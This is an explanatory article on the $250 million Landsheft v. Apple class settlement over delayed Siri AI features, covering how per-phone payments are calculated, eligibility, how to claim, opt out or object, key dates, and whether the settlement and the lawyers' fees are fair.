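Apple seems unlikely to need its right to cancel the settlement. The class has about 36 million members, so even a 1% opt-out rate would mean 360,000 individual requests. The opt-out deadline is 21 December 2026. The administrator must report the total by 28 December, and Apple has until 10 January 2027 to cancel.

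## Calculating the payment for each iPhone

If the settlement takes effect, the payment for each phone will depend on how much of the $250 million remains after costs and how many phones people successfully claim for. The administrator divides the first number by the second:

payment per device = net settlement amount ÷ number of validly claimed devices, up to a maximum of $95

The net settlement amount is what remains after administration costs, the lawyers' fees and expenses, and the awards to named plaintiffs. The phone's price and model don't affect the payment, so the owner of a $599 iPhone 16e receives the same amount as someone who paid $1,400. People who bought several eligible phones can claim for each one. At $61 per device, Tyshaun Butler, the named plaintiff who pre-ordered two phones, would receive $122.

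### Why $25 is not a minimum

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* sets a "presumptive payment" of $25 per device. To calculate the actual payment, the administrator multiplies the number of valid devices by $25 and compares the total with the money available. Each payment rises proportionally if there is more than enough money and shrinks if there is too little.

If the net settlement amount is about $173.8 million and people claim for 5 million phones, the claims come to $125 million at $25 each. The fund holds 1.39 times that amount, so the payment for each phone rises to $34.77. With 10 million phones, the claims would come to $250 million, and the payment for each phone would fall to $17.38. Dividing $173.8 million by the number of phones gives the same results, so the $25 doesn't affect what anyone receives.

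Several news reports have treated $25 as a minimum. Money Talks News' *Apple Siri Settlement Deadline Nearing* (2026) listed possible payments of "$25 to $95 per device", and Gizchina's *Apple's AI Lawsuit Payout* (2026) gave the same range. The agreement caps payments at $95 per device, at least in the first round, but does not guarantee a minimum.

### What comes out of the $250 million

The buyers' lawyers set out the largest deductions they expected in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*.

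| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total settlement amount | $250,000,000 |
| Notices and administration, including postage | −$5,444,056 |
| Lawyers' fees, at 28% of the fund | −$70,000,000 |
| Lawyers' expenses | −$600,000 |
| Awards to 65 named plaintiffs, at $2,000 each | −$130,000 |
| **Net settlement amount, before interest and tax** | **$173,825,944** |

About 70 cents of every dollar would therefore go to claimants. The administration cost comes to about 15 cents for each of the roughly 36 million class members. The expenses include about $349,000 that the lawyers had spent by May 2026, mostly on experts, mediation and managing electronic documents. The other $251,000 was their allowance for finishing the case.

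Lawyers' fees make up 92% of the deductions, so they are the only deduction that could noticeably change a buyer's payment. The judge will decide separately whether the lawyers' request for 28% of the fund is justified. If they received 25% instead, claimants would share another $7.5 million, which would add about $2.63 to each payment with 2.85 million claimed phones. Refusing all the expenses and all the awards to named plaintiffs would add only 26 cents.

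Interest and any tax on the fund are unlikely to change the payment much if nobody appeals, because the administrator should pay claimants soon after Apple transfers most of the money. At 4% a year, $173.8 million earns about $580,000 in a month, or 20 cents a phone if people claim for 2.85 million phones.

A long appeal could increase the interest the settlement fund earns. Once Apple had paid in the remaining money, the fund would earn about $7 million each additional year at the same rate. That would add only about $2.40 per phone before tax.

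### How the payment changes with the number of claims

The table covers all 37.08 million eligible devices and assumes the judge allows every deduction in full.

| Validly claimed devices | Share of all eligible devices | Payment per device |
|---|---|---|
| 37.08 million | 100% | $4.69 |
| 18.54 million | 50% | $9.38 |
| 6.95 million | 18.8% | $25 |
| 3.71 million | 10% | $46.88 |
| 2.85 million | 7.7% | $61 |
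| 1.83 million | 4.9% | $95 |
| Fewer than 1.83 million | Below 4.9% | $95, with money left over |

TidBITS, a newsletter about Apple products, made a similar calculation in May. Lake reports that it put the thresholds at about 7 million claims for $25 payments and 1.8 million for $95 payments.

A payment of $61 or $95 per phone is possible only because most buyers will probably never file a claim. If everyone did, the payment would be less than $5 per phone.

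Between the two thresholds, doubling the number of claims halves the payment. An extra 100,000 phones would reduce the payment for each phone by about $2 if people had already claimed for 2.85 million, but by only about 35 cents if they had claimed for 6.95 million. The formula counts only valid claims, so honest claimants receive more when the administrator rejects false ones, especially if few people file.

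### What earlier settlements suggest

The lawyers provided the court with figures from four earlier settlements over phones, watches and voice assistants. The last column below applies each settlement's claim rate to the number of eligible iPhones.

| Settlement | What the case was about | Class members | Claim rate | Payment per iPhone at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lopez v. Apple* | Alleged recording of private conversations by Siri | 85 million | 2.57% | $95, with about $83 million left over |
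| *Smith v. Apple* | Apple Watch screens that allegedly cracked because of a defect | 541,552 | 3.35% | $95, with about $56 million left over |
| *In re Apple Inc. Device Performance Litigation* | Slower performance on older iPhones | 90.1 million | 3.6% | $95, with about $47 million left over |
| *In re Nexus 6P Products Liability Litigation* | Phones with alleged battery and restarting faults | 500,000 | 18% | About $26 |

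The claim rates in all three Apple settlements were low enough to produce the maximum payment here. The Nexus case shows that a rate close to 19% is possible, but it is a poor guide to how 36 million iPhone buyers will behave. Its class was small, and buyers with proof of a defect could receive up to $325, which gave them a much better reason to look for a receipt.

These rates appear to be based on people or claims, while the *Landsheft* formula uses the number of devices, which can be much larger. In *Lopez*, 2.57% of the class is about 2.2 million people. After the lawyers' fees, that settlement had enough money to pay the listed $20 on about 3.3 million devices. Unless a lot of money was left over, many people must have claimed for more than one device.

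The gap should be smaller in *Landsheft*, because class members bought an average of only about 1.03 eligible phones each within ten months. But companies can also claim, and one that bought hundreds of phones for its staff would count as a single class member. If companies are more likely to file than individuals, the share of devices claimed could be well above the share of class members claiming.

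There are other reasons to expect a higher claims rate than in the earlier Apple cases. Nearly every class member should receive a direct notice, those with an email address should also get at least two reminders, and the claim form is partly filled in. Articles about payments of up to $95 probably help too.

The two sides evidently expected these efforts to work, since they explained at a hearing on 8 July 2026 why payments were unlikely to reach the maximum. In its preliminary approval order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded a "low probability" of maximum payments because of the planned notices. Payments would fall below the maximum only if people claimed for more than 4.9% of the phones, a higher rate than in any of the three Apple settlements on the lawyers' list.

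### What happens to leftover money

If people claim for 3.6% of the eligible phones, the same rate as in the device performance settlement, the administrator would pay $95 on each of about 1.33 million phones, or $126.8 million in total. That would leave $47 million, more than a quarter of the net settlement amount.

Apple can't take that money back, so its lawyers and the buyers' lawyers would first discuss how to distribute it. They could propose a second payment to the people who had already filed claims. Distributing the whole $47 million would bring the total payment to about $130 per phone.

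That would be more than twice the $61.06 that the buyers' own experts estimated as the average loss, so a judge might hesitate to approve it. But the alternative would be to give the money to an outside organization instead of the buyers. Judge Noël Wise has not ruled out payments above the per-device maximum of $95, but the July order requires the two sides to report to the court before paying anyone more than that.

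If another payment to class members isn't practical, the money goes to a suitable organization, an arrangement known as cy pres. The two sides choose the recipient together, and the court must approve it. If they can't agree, each side submits its own proposal. The settlement agreement doesn't name an organization.

The choice of recipient could cause trouble if the sum is large. In *Dennis v. Kellogg* (2012), the appeals court for the western states rejected a settlement over cereal advertising that would have sent food to charities for the poor, because feeding people, though worthy, had too little to do with protecting consumers from false advertising. A group that investigates misleading technology ads would be a safer choice in *Landsheft* than, for example, a general scholarship fund.

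Some money may also remain even if payments never reach $95, because some people forget to cash their checks. A check expires after 120 days, and the recipient then has 30 days to request a new one before losing the payment. The administrator must follow up with people who have not cashed their checks within 60 days, but only where the cost is reasonable.

The agreement is less clear about where money from uncashed payments goes in this case, because its instructions for leftovers are written for payments that have reached $95. The same process would probably apply. If 3% of a $61 payout went uncashed, the remaining $5.2 million would give everyone else less than $2 per phone, which might not be worth sending.

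### The lawyers' estimate of at least $61

In November 2026 the buyers' lawyers gave a more optimistic forecast in their request for fees, expenses and awards. On 21 November, MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) reported that claimants would likely receive at least $61 per eligible iPhone, based on early participation.

That figure is close to the experts' $61.06 because the lawyers were using the experts' number as a benchmark. According to Lake, they wrote that claimants would likely receive the full $61.06 per device that the experts said buyers had overpaid, "if not more". Their own calculation, dividing the fund by the expected number of claims, could therefore have produced $65, $80 or the full $95 rather than $61.

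They probably chose that benchmark because a judge deciding on a $70 million fee would be more impressed by claimants recovering their entire estimated loss than by a $61 payment with no context. The comparison is accurate, but it covers only people who claim. If the same money were divided among all eligible phones, it would come to $4.69 each, less than 8% of the estimated loss per phone.

Lake does not give the number of claims behind the forecast, but an upper limit can be calculated from the formula. If the lawyers used the same deductions as in May, they must have expected valid claims for no more than about 2.85 million devices, or 7.7% of the eligible phones, because a higher number would reduce payments below $61.06.

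The number of claims they had received by mid-November is harder to infer. The claim period opened on 21 September and runs for 13 weeks, so the request was due eight weeks in. At a steady pace, claims for about 1.75 million devices by then would grow to 2.85 million by the deadline. But people often respond in bursts, after receiving a notice or reminder or shortly before the deadline. The total also depends on how many claims the administrator rejects.

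The forecast holds only if filings don't jump sharply before the 21 December deadline. News of a likely $61 payment, which is more tempting than $25, could encourage more people to file. Each payment would be about $43 if the final total reached 4 million phones, and about $35 if it reached 5 million. Payments would fall below $25 only if claims exceeded the lawyers' implied limit by more than 4 million phones, which looks unlikely but possible.

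The administrator must give both sides' lawyers a report on the claims by 31 December. The lawyers then have ten days to try to resolve any disagreements about which claims are valid, and the judge can decide any they can't resolve. The request for final approval is due 35 days before the hearing, which is 20 January 2027 if the hearing stays on 24 February. By then the lawyers should be able to replace their forecast with a payment calculated from an almost complete count of claims, though the judge's decision on fees could still change the payment by a few dollars.

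## Claiming, opting out or objecting

People who bought an eligible iPhone have until 21 December 2026 to file a claim, opt out of the settlement or object to it.

### Who is in the class

A buyer belongs to the settlement class if all of these are true:

- The phone is an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, 16, 16 Plus, 16 Pro, 16 Pro Max or 16e.
- The buyer bought it between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025.
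- The purchase took place in the United States.
- The buyer lives in the United States.
- The buyer did not buy it to resell.

The class excludes Apple's directors, officers and employees, so an Apple Store worker who bought an iPhone 16 at launch can't claim. It also excludes the judge, the judge's staff and their immediate families.

Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release*, the resale exclusion covers only phones bought for resale, so a person who used an iPhone 16 for a year and then sold it still qualifies. Lake describes eligible buyers more narrowly as people who "did not resell it", which would exclude anyone who has since sold or traded in their phone.

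| Situation | Can the buyer claim? |
|---|---|
| Phone bought through a carrier | Yes. The seller doesn't have to be Apple, and Peter Landsheft bought his phone this way |
| Two eligible phones | Yes, for both |
| Phones a company bought for its staff | Yes, but the company claims, not the employees |
| Ordinary iPhone 15 or 15 Plus | No |
| iPad or Mac | No, although Apple announced Apple Intelligence for these too |
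| Phone given as a gift | The giver can, but the recipient probably can't |
| Second-hand phone | Unclear |

Claiming for a phone given as a gift can be confusing because the class consists of purchasers, while the claim form identifies a phone by details that usually belong to its user. The administrator might even send the notice to the recipient. But claimants must certify that they bought the phone, which a recipient can't truthfully do. A parent who bought a phone for a teenager should therefore file the claim, using the serial number.

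It is less clear whether buyers of second-hand phones can claim. The definition does not require the phone to be new, so someone who bought a used iPhone 15 Pro from a neighbor in November 2024 seems to meet every condition. But the first owner may also have bought it within the class period, only one payment is allowed per phone, and the agreement has no rule for choosing between the two owners. The buyers' experts based their damages estimate on Apple's own sales, which suggests that the lawyers were thinking of first sales. A second-hand buyer has a reasonable argument from the wording, especially if the first owner bought the phone before June 2024, but the administrator could reject the claim.

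Eligibility is uncertain in a few other cases. The agreement gives no date for the residence test, so it is unclear whether someone who bought a phone in Ohio and later moved to Canada still qualifies. It also doesn't specify whether a phone ordered on 29 March 2025 and delivered in April counts. A buyer who returned the phone for a refund did purchase it, but has no obvious loss to recover. Anyone in doubt can call the administrator's helpline at 888-988-8945.

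### Filing a claim

Verita Global, the court-appointed settlement administrator, runs the official site, SmartphoneAISettlement.com. The site was live on 21 September, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026).

Buyers can file a claim even if they never received a notice. Verita emails class members where it can and sends postcards to people for whom it has only a postal address. But the agreement lets it stop mailing postcards if sending more is unlikely to raise participation much, so some buyers may never get one.

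Claimants first enter their contact details and identify the phone. AARP's *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple’s $250 Million Settlement* (2026) explains that claimants can use the claim ID and PIN from their notice or the phone's serial number. The serial number is in the iPhone's settings, under General and then About, and on the original box. It may also be on the receipt.

People who no longer have the phone should still be able to claim. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri Settlement* (2026) predicted this before the site opened, and the draft form attached to the agreement supports it by letting anyone without a serial number give their Apple Account email address and the iPhone's phone number instead. CBS News' *Apple settlement offers eligible iPhone owners up to $95* mentions only the serial number, so a buyer who has neither the phone nor the box may need to ask the helpline.

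Claimants don't have to submit a receipt with the draft form, but according to the form, Verita may audit claims, so a receipt is worth keeping. It could also help someone whose phone Apple replaced under warranty, because the replacement has a different serial number from the phone they bought.

Individuals must file a separate form for each phone. A company can attach a list of phones to one form, but an employee with personal knowledge of the purchases has to sign it.

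AARP lists PayPal, Venmo, electronic transfer and check as ways to receive the money. Under the draft form, people who want a digital payment must claim online. Those who claim by mail receive a paper check and must have their form postmarked by 21 December.

### The statement about Siri

Claimants must also certify that when they bought the phone they "expected to receive a Siri Apple Intelligence feature and did not receive it". This wording comes from the May draft. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the draft in July and allowed only minor changes without a further order, so the live form should contain the same or nearly the same statement.

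The class definition has no such condition, so someone who bought an iPhone 16 for its camera and had never heard of Apple Intelligence is in the class but can't honestly file a claim. The release will still bind them unless they opt out.

The words "did not receive it" may puzzle people who now use Siri AI, which Apple released a week before claims opened. The phrase most naturally refers to what buyers got at purchase or within the time they expected. If late delivery disqualified people, almost everyone who had kept and updated their phone would be ineligible. The two sides can't have intended that, because the agreement mentions Apple's plans to deliver more Siri features.

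A buyer who knew about the delay in March 2025 could also sign truthfully, but only if they still expected the features to arrive later.

Claimants certify that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge, though not under penalty of perjury, and Apple can still sue over fraudulent claims.

### Comparing the four choices

| Choice | What the buyer gains | What the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|
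| Claim | A payment, which the buyers' lawyers expect to be at least $61 per phone | The right to sue Apple over the same facts |
| Do nothing | Nothing | The payment and the right to sue |
| Opt out | Keeps the right to sue | The payment and the right to object |
| Object | A chance to persuade the judge, and to appeal if that fails | The right to sue, if the judge approves the deal anyway |

Buyers can both claim and object. Objecting doesn't reduce a buyer's payment or delay it relative to other claimants' payments, and objectors who filed a claim are paid if the settlement is upheld. Buyers who both claim and opt out are treated as having opted out and receive nothing, though the agreement lets them withdraw the opt-out.

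Claiming makes the most sense for most people who can truthfully sign the form. It takes a few minutes, and they would lose the same rights by doing nothing.

### How to opt out

A buyer who wants to leave the class must send Verita a request of their own. The May agreement mentioned only regular mail, but the July order also allows email, using the address on the settlement website. The order requires:

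- the buyer's name, postal address and email address
- the buyer's signature
- the case name and number, *Landsheft, et al. v. Apple Inc.*, No. 5:25-cv-02668
- a clear statement that the buyer wants to opt out

The agreement also asks for a telephone number and a date, so including both is safest. Mailed requests go to P.O. Box 301132, Los Angeles, CA 90030-1132, and must be postmarked by 21 December. Nobody can opt out for another adult, even a spouse, but a representative can act for a child or a company.

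A buyer who opts out would still have to sue Apple separately, prove their case and pay their own costs. Small claims court is probably the most realistic option, since people can usually use it without a lawyer. Claims under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act generally expire after three years, which for the earliest buyers means June 2027. The class action may have paused that time limit, but relying on this without legal advice would be risky.

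### How to object

Objections go to the court, not to Verita. A class member can file one electronically or mail it to the federal courthouse at 280 South 1st Street, San Jose, CA 95113. It has to include:

- the name, address, telephone number and email address of the objector and any lawyer representing them
- the case name and number
- enough information to show that the objector belongs to the class
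- detailed reasons, with any supporting evidence
- whether the objection concerns only the objector, part of the class or everyone
- any other cases in which the objector or their lawyer has objected in the past five years
- the objector's signature and the date

The order allows objections that "substantially" comply, so a small omission shouldn't invalidate one. Anyone who wants to speak at the hearing must say so in the objection. Attendance is optional, and the judge will consider a written objection either way.

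An objector can challenge the whole deal or only part of it, such as the lawyers' fees or the awards to named plaintiffs. Judge Wise can't rewrite the settlement to make Apple pay more, so someone who objects that $250 million is too little is asking the judge to reject the deal and risk losing that money for the chance of a better result. A challenge to the fees is less drastic, because the settlement can stand even if the lawyers receive less than they requested.

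The deadline to object is 21 December. Class members have had time to read the fee request, which the buyers' lawyers filed in November, but the final count of claims and the lawyers' full argument for approval will come after the deadline.

### What can go wrong

Verita pays once for each phone and rejects duplicate claims. Two members of a household, or the giver and recipient of a gift, might both claim for the same phone by mistake. The agreement also requires "robust fraud prevention protocols" but doesn't describe them.

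A claim with an honest mistake may still be accepted. According to the draft form, Verita will reject incomplete claims, but the agreement requires it to discuss fixable problems with the buyers' lawyers. But the validation rules give claimants no appeal of their own, so it is better to check the serial number and contact details before submitting.

Fraudsters may also target buyers. AARP warns that some class action notices are scams. A genuine email from Verita contains a claim ID and PIN, but a scammer could make these up. Typing the website's address is safer than following a link. The draft form doesn't ask for an Apple password, a Social Security number or a fee, so a message requesting any of these is almost certainly fake.

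The judge can extend the claim deadline for good cause, but nobody should count on it.

Successful claimants can still lose the money if they don't cash their checks in time. Both paper and electronic checks expire 120 days after Verita issues them, and the recipient then has 30 days to ask for a replacement. Payments are unlikely to go out before spring 2027, so anyone who moves or changes their email address before then should tell Verita.

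### The calendar

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 21 September 2026 | Verita starts sending notices, and the claims site opens |
| **21 December 2026** | **Last day to claim, opt out or object** |
| 28 December 2026 | Verita reports the number of opt-outs |
| 31 December 2026 | Verita reports on the claims it has received |
| 10 January 2027 | Last day for Apple to cancel if too many people opt out |
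| 20 January 2027 | The buyers' lawyers request final approval |
| 10 February 2027 | Last day for objectors' lawyers to notify the court that they will appear |
| 17 February 2027 | Last day for either side to respond to objections |
| 24 February 2027 | Final approval hearing |
| About 27 March 2027 | Effective date |
| By about 26 May 2027 | Verita sends payments |
| About 23 September 2027 | Uncashed checks expire |
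| About 23 October 2027 | Last day to request a replacement check |

The last four dates are estimates. They assume that the judge approves the settlement and enters judgment on the day of the hearing, that nobody appeals, and that Verita takes the full 60 days to pay. Judges often take longer to rule, which would push all four dates back.

The July order gave a later hearing date, 29 September 2027, but MacRumors reported in August that the judge had set the hearing for 24 February. The February date fits the order's requirement that the hearing take place at least 60 days after the deadline for objections, so no earlier than 19 February. The date could still change, so the settlement website is the best place to check.

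The effective date comes about a month after final approval because federal rules normally allow 30 days for an appeal. Class members who don't object on time can't appeal, so the number of objections filed by 21 December will be an early sign of the risk of delay.

An appeal would delay the effective date until the appeals court had ruled and the time to seek further review, including by the Supreme Court, had run out. If someone appealed in March 2027, the appeals court upheld the settlement a year later and nobody sought further review, buyers might not be paid until late summer 2028. The two sides could agree to an earlier effective date, but neither has to.

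A dispute over the lawyers' fees alone could cause the same delay, because under the agreement the effective date can't come until any appeal over the fees or the awards to named plaintiffs is over. The lawyers could collect their fees during that appeal, before buyers receive their checks.

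## Judging whether the settlement and the lawyers' fees are fair

At the final hearing, Judge Wise must decide whether $250 million is a fair price for the claims of about 36 million people, and how much of it their lawyers should receive. Apple and the buyers' lawyers both want the deal approved, so unless someone objects, the judge will hear only arguments in its favor. That is awkward for a court, which normally chooses between two opposing sides.

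### The test under Rule 23(e)

A judge may approve a class settlement only after finding it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Rule 23(e)(2) of the federal rules tells the judge to consider:

- whether the named plaintiffs and the lawyers represented the class well
- whether the two sides negotiated at arm's length, as real opponents
- whether the class gets enough, given the cost, risk and delay of a trial, the way the money will reach people, the lawyers' fees and any side agreements
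- whether the deal treats class members fairly compared with one another

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has an older list of eight factors that covers many of the same issues, as well as the views of experienced lawyers and the reaction of class members.

The plan for distributing the money looks sound. The administrator, Verita, has hired another company, Covalynt, to update old contact details and catch fraudulent claims. Tsai quotes the blogger John Gruber, who wasted time on several attempts to use the claims site and then found that the bank transfer form wouldn't let him paste his account number. Such problems are irritating but unlikely to trouble a judge.

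### Why an early settlement gets closer scrutiny

*Landsheft* settled before a judge had certified the class, that is, ruled that the case could go ahead on behalf of the whole group. Certification lets the plaintiffs' lawyers bargain from a stronger position, because the company then faces a trial against everyone in the group at once.

A low early settlement can serve the lawyers on both sides, because the company gets protection from millions of possible claims and the plaintiffs' lawyers get a large fee for relatively little work. The Ninth Circuit therefore requires judges to look harder for signs of collusion when no court has yet certified a class. In *In re Bluetooth Headset Products Liability Litigation* (2011), the court sent back a settlement that allowed the lawyers up to $800,000 and gave $100,000 to charity, but gave the headset buyers no money.

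In an earlier class action, owners of older iPhones accused Apple of slowing down their phones to cope with aging batteries. A trial judge approved a settlement of at least $310 million in 2021, but the Ninth Circuit set that approval aside in 2022 because the judge had presumed that a deal negotiated at arm's length was fair. Judges can't presume that when the parties settle before the class is certified. The trial judge reviewed the settlement again and approved it in 2023, and owners were paid in January 2024, almost three years after the first approval.

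Judge Wise's preliminary order describes the *Landsheft* negotiations as "non-collusive", but it is a weak guide to the final decision. The footer still reads "[PROPOSED] ORDER", so the lawyers probably drafted most of the text, as is common at this stage. The order contains no analysis of whether $250 million is enough. The passages on particular disputes, such as payments above $95, probably reveal more of the judge's own thinking. To avoid a repeat of the battery case, Wise will need to explain the final decision in more detail.

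### The three warning signs in *Briseno v. Henderson*

In *Briseno v. Henderson* (2021), shoppers sued over Wesson cooking oil labeled "100% Natural" although it came from genetically modified plants. Under the settlement, they claimed less than $1 million in total, while their lawyers were to receive nearly $7 million. The Ninth Circuit rejected the deal. It told judges to look for three signs that lawyers have put their own interests ahead of their clients', even when a settlement is reached after the class is certified.

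The lawyers' fee would be far smaller relative to what the class gets than it was in *Briseno*. The *Landsheft* lawyers said in May that they would ask for up to 28% of the fund, or $70 million. If the judge allows every deduction, about $173.8 million will remain for claimants, roughly two and a half times the lawyers' fee.

The comparison would be less favorable if few people claimed. At the 3.6% claim rate of the battery case, the $95 cap would limit the first round of payments to about $127 million, and the lawyers would get 36% of the combined money paid to them and the claimants. At the 2.57% rate of the Siri privacy case, they would get 44%. A second payment to claimants would largely fix this, but a donation to an outside organization would not. The lawyers' November forecast of at least $61 per phone makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

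A **clear sailing arrangement** is a promise by the company not to challenge the fee for the plaintiffs' lawyers. It is suspicious because the lawyers may have accepted less for the class in return. According to the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, the agreement contains no such promise and there are no undisclosed side deals about fees.

Apple is free to object to the lawyers' fees, but it has no financial reason to, since it pays $250 million either way. Daily Journal reported that in an earlier lawsuit by Apple investors, the company took no position on a request for $122 million in fees. The judge will probably have to question the fee without Apple's help.

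If a settlement returns unawarded fees to the company, cutting the lawyers' fee saves the company money but gains the class nothing, so nobody has much reason to object to the fee. Under the *Landsheft* agreement, any amount the judge cuts from the fee stays in the fund for the buyers.

The agreement avoids the second and third signs. Whether it avoids the first depends on how many people file claims and how much the judge awards the lawyers.

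### Whether $250 million is enough

The settlement is about 11% of $2.26 billion, the most the buyers' experts said the class could win on their theory. Before deductions, it is $6.74 for each phone sold.

A low percentage doesn't by itself make a settlement unfair, because a lawsuit is worth less than the amount it might win. As a hypothetical example, if the buyers had an 80% chance of surviving Apple's motion to dismiss, then a 50% chance of winning class certification and a 50% chance of winning the trial, their overall chance of success would be 20%.

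The table applies that chance to the experts' full figure and to two rough estimates of the loss from late delivery. Both estimates spread the experts' premium over three years of use.

| What the buyers might win at trial | Total | Value at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The full 5.5% price premium | $2.26 billion | $453 million |
| The premium for a two-year wait | $1.5 billion | $300 million |
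| The premium for one year, if Apple's small print excuses the other | $750 million | $150 million |

On these assumptions, $250 million is a reasonable price. If the buyers had a 40% chance of winning, the settlement is too low in every row. If they had a 10% chance, even a claim for the full premium would be worth less than the settlement.

The hurdles to certification and the *Waller* argument about a free update support the lower odds. A trial and appeals could also have taken years, and money is worth more to a buyer in 2027 than the same amount in 2030.

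Apple could, however, have lost more than $2.26 billion. That figure leaves out punitive damages and the extra amounts available under some state laws, which would have mattered most if Apple's internal records showed that its managers knew the features could not arrive on time. The buyers' lawyers have seen some of those records and still recommend the deal, which is evidence in its favor, but they will earn tens of millions of dollars if the judge approves it.

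The settlement amount is defensible but not generous. A judge would need a good reason to reject it, such as new evidence that the buyers' case was much stronger than it appeared.

### How earlier settlements compare

The Northern District of California asks lawyers to compare their settlement with similar ones. Clarkson and colleagues pointed to a case about faulty MacBook keyboards, where a judge approved a settlement worth about 9% to 28% of the estimated damages. At 11%, *Landsheft* is near the bottom of that range but above the roughly 6% recovered in *Lopez v. Apple*, the Siri privacy case. Apple paid $95 million in that case, and the lawyers had estimated that it could owe about $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

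The next table divides each fund by the number of people in the class, whether or not they claimed.

| Settlement | Fund | Fund per class member | Lawyers' fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Landsheft* | $250 million | $6.94 | Up to 28% |
| Slower iPhones with old batteries | $310 million or more | $3.44 or more | 26% |
| Siri privacy (*Lopez*) | $95 million | $1.12 | 30% |
| Cracked Apple Watch screens (*Smith*) | $20 million | $36.93 | 25% |
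| Nexus 6P faults | $9.75 million | $19.50 | 23.5% |

The *Landsheft* settlement pays about twice as much per person as the minimum in the battery case and six times as much as the Siri privacy case. The Watch and Nexus settlements paid far more, but those buyers complained of faults that could leave a device broken, while an iPhone without the new Siri still did everything else.

The lawyers' comparison also listed a payment for each case, which could mislead a reader. It listed $20 per device for the Siri privacy settlement, but Open Class Actions' *Apple Intelligence $250M Settlement* puts the actual payment at about $8. It listed $25 for the battery case, where claimants received about $92. The amounts announced at the start of a settlement can be too high or too low, so the fund per class member is a better basis for comparison.

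### The case for and against a $70 million fee

Judges in the Ninth Circuit usually start from a fee of 25% of the settlement fund and adjust it for the result, the risk the lawyers took and the quality of their work. They often check the resulting fee against the lodestar, which is the lawyers' hours multiplied by their hourly rates. The Ninth Circuit warned in *Bluetooth* that 25% of a very large fund can be a windfall for the lawyers.

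By May 2026, the buyers' lawyers had worked 12,724 hours, worth $11.9 million (the "lodestar") at an average of about $936 an hour. The three lead firms did about 93% of the work. A $70 million fee would be 5.9 times the lodestar, or about $5,500 an hour. A reader of Tsai's blog complained in May that $70 million was like paying for 70,000 hours at $1,000 each, but the lawyers had reported less than a fifth of that many hours.

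The usual reference point is *Vizcaino v. Microsoft* (2002), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a fee that was also 28% of the fund. That fee was 3.65 times the lodestar, and the lawyers had fought the case for about a decade. The court surveyed 24 other large settlements, and in 20 of them the fee was between 1 and 4 times the lodestar.

The lawyers have kept working since May, so the multiple has probably fallen a little. They promised the judge a full audit of their hours and filed their formal fee request in November. To bring a $70 million fee down to four times the lodestar, they would have needed to work almost 6,000 more hours at the same average rate. That would have increased their hours by nearly half, after both sides had already settled the case.

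Judges in the same district have ruled on such requests in two other Apple cases. One, *Grace v. Apple*, was about an alleged plan to stop FaceTime working on older iPhones. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Attorneys' Fees* (2021), Judge Lucy Koh awarded the lawyers $5.04 million, or 28% of the $18 million settlement. She went moderately above 25% partly because the lawyers had brought a novel claim and mastered technical material. The *Landsheft* lawyers can say the same about AI advertising. But Koh had already certified a class in *Grace*, and the extra three percentage points came to only $540,000, compared with $7.5 million in *Landsheft*.

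Apple settled the investor case, which is closer in size, for $490 million. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cut the lawyers' fee from $122 million to $110 million, or about 22% of the fund, after checking it against the lodestar.

The table applies these reference points to *Landsheft*, using the hours from May. The last column assumes that people claim for 2.85 million phones.

| Basis for the fee | Fee | Share of fund | Multiple of lodestar | Extra for each claimed phone |
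|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 28% maximum | $70.0 million | 28% | 5.9 | None |
| The usual starting point | $62.5 million | 25% | 5.2 | $2.63 |
| The share in the Apple investor case | $56.1 million | 22.4% | 4.7 | $4.87 |
| Four times the lodestar | $47.6 million | 19.1% | 4.0 | $7.84 |
| The multiple in *Vizcaino* | $43.5 million | 17.4% | 3.65 | $9.31 |

The lawyers' best argument is that they risked earning nothing if they lost, so their successful cases have to pay for the unsuccessful ones. A multiple of 5.9 would let them break even if they were paid in about one of every six such cases. That rate is close to the invented 20% chance of winning at trial used earlier, which seems to support the request.

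But lawyers also get paid when a case settles, and a settlement was surely much more likely than a win at trial. By the time Peter Landsheft sued, Apple had announced the delay and withdrawn its main commercial. The advertisements were public, and Apple had good reason to avoid a long lawsuit. A multiple of almost six seems too high for that level of risk.

Paying strictly by the hour would instead reward lawyers for spending more time on a case. In April 2026, a judge considering Google's $700 million settlement with states and consumers criticized a request for $85 million in fees and called the 100,000 hours reported by the consumers' lawyers "grotesquely bloated" (Eslinger, 2026, *Google $700M Deal Nears Approval As Judge Questions Fees*). The *Landsheft* lawyers reported about an eighth as many hours, and a percentage fee rewards them for finishing quickly. Buyers also benefit from a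 quick settlement, as long as the lawyers didn't accept too little to get it.

Judges sometimes approve high percentages. *Apple Users' Attys Near OK On $28.5M Fees For Privacy Deal* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that the judge in the Siri privacy case called a 30% fee of $28.5 million "legally appropriate". Judge Wise could therefore award the full 28% in *Landsheft* without it being unprecedented. On the figures from May, though, 25% already looks generous, and a fee of around 20% would still pay the lawyers about four times their normal rates.

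The lawyers have said they will ask the judge to hold back 10% of their fee until they have accounted for the payments to the class. This follows Judge Wise's standing instructions for civil cases. With a $70 million fee, the amount held back would be $7 million.

### Whether some buyers should get more than others

The first formal opposition to the deal came from five named plaintiffs. On 19 May 2026, Michael Accardi, Brian Beach, Sam Leone, Amanda Marrocco and Adam Ragsdale asked Judge Wise to consider dividing the class. Their law firm, Pomerantz, belongs to the executive committee of plaintiffs' firms in the case.

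They wanted subclasses, smaller groups with their own representatives and often their own lawyers. Each group could then have bargained for its own share.

According to the July order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Wise refused because enhanced Siri had the same underlying value on every eligible phone, and because the five plaintiffs had not raised the issue or proposed subclasses in their own complaint.

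The judge's first reason works well for differences between models but less well for differences between dates, because a claim's value depends on the chance of proving it as well as the size of the loss.

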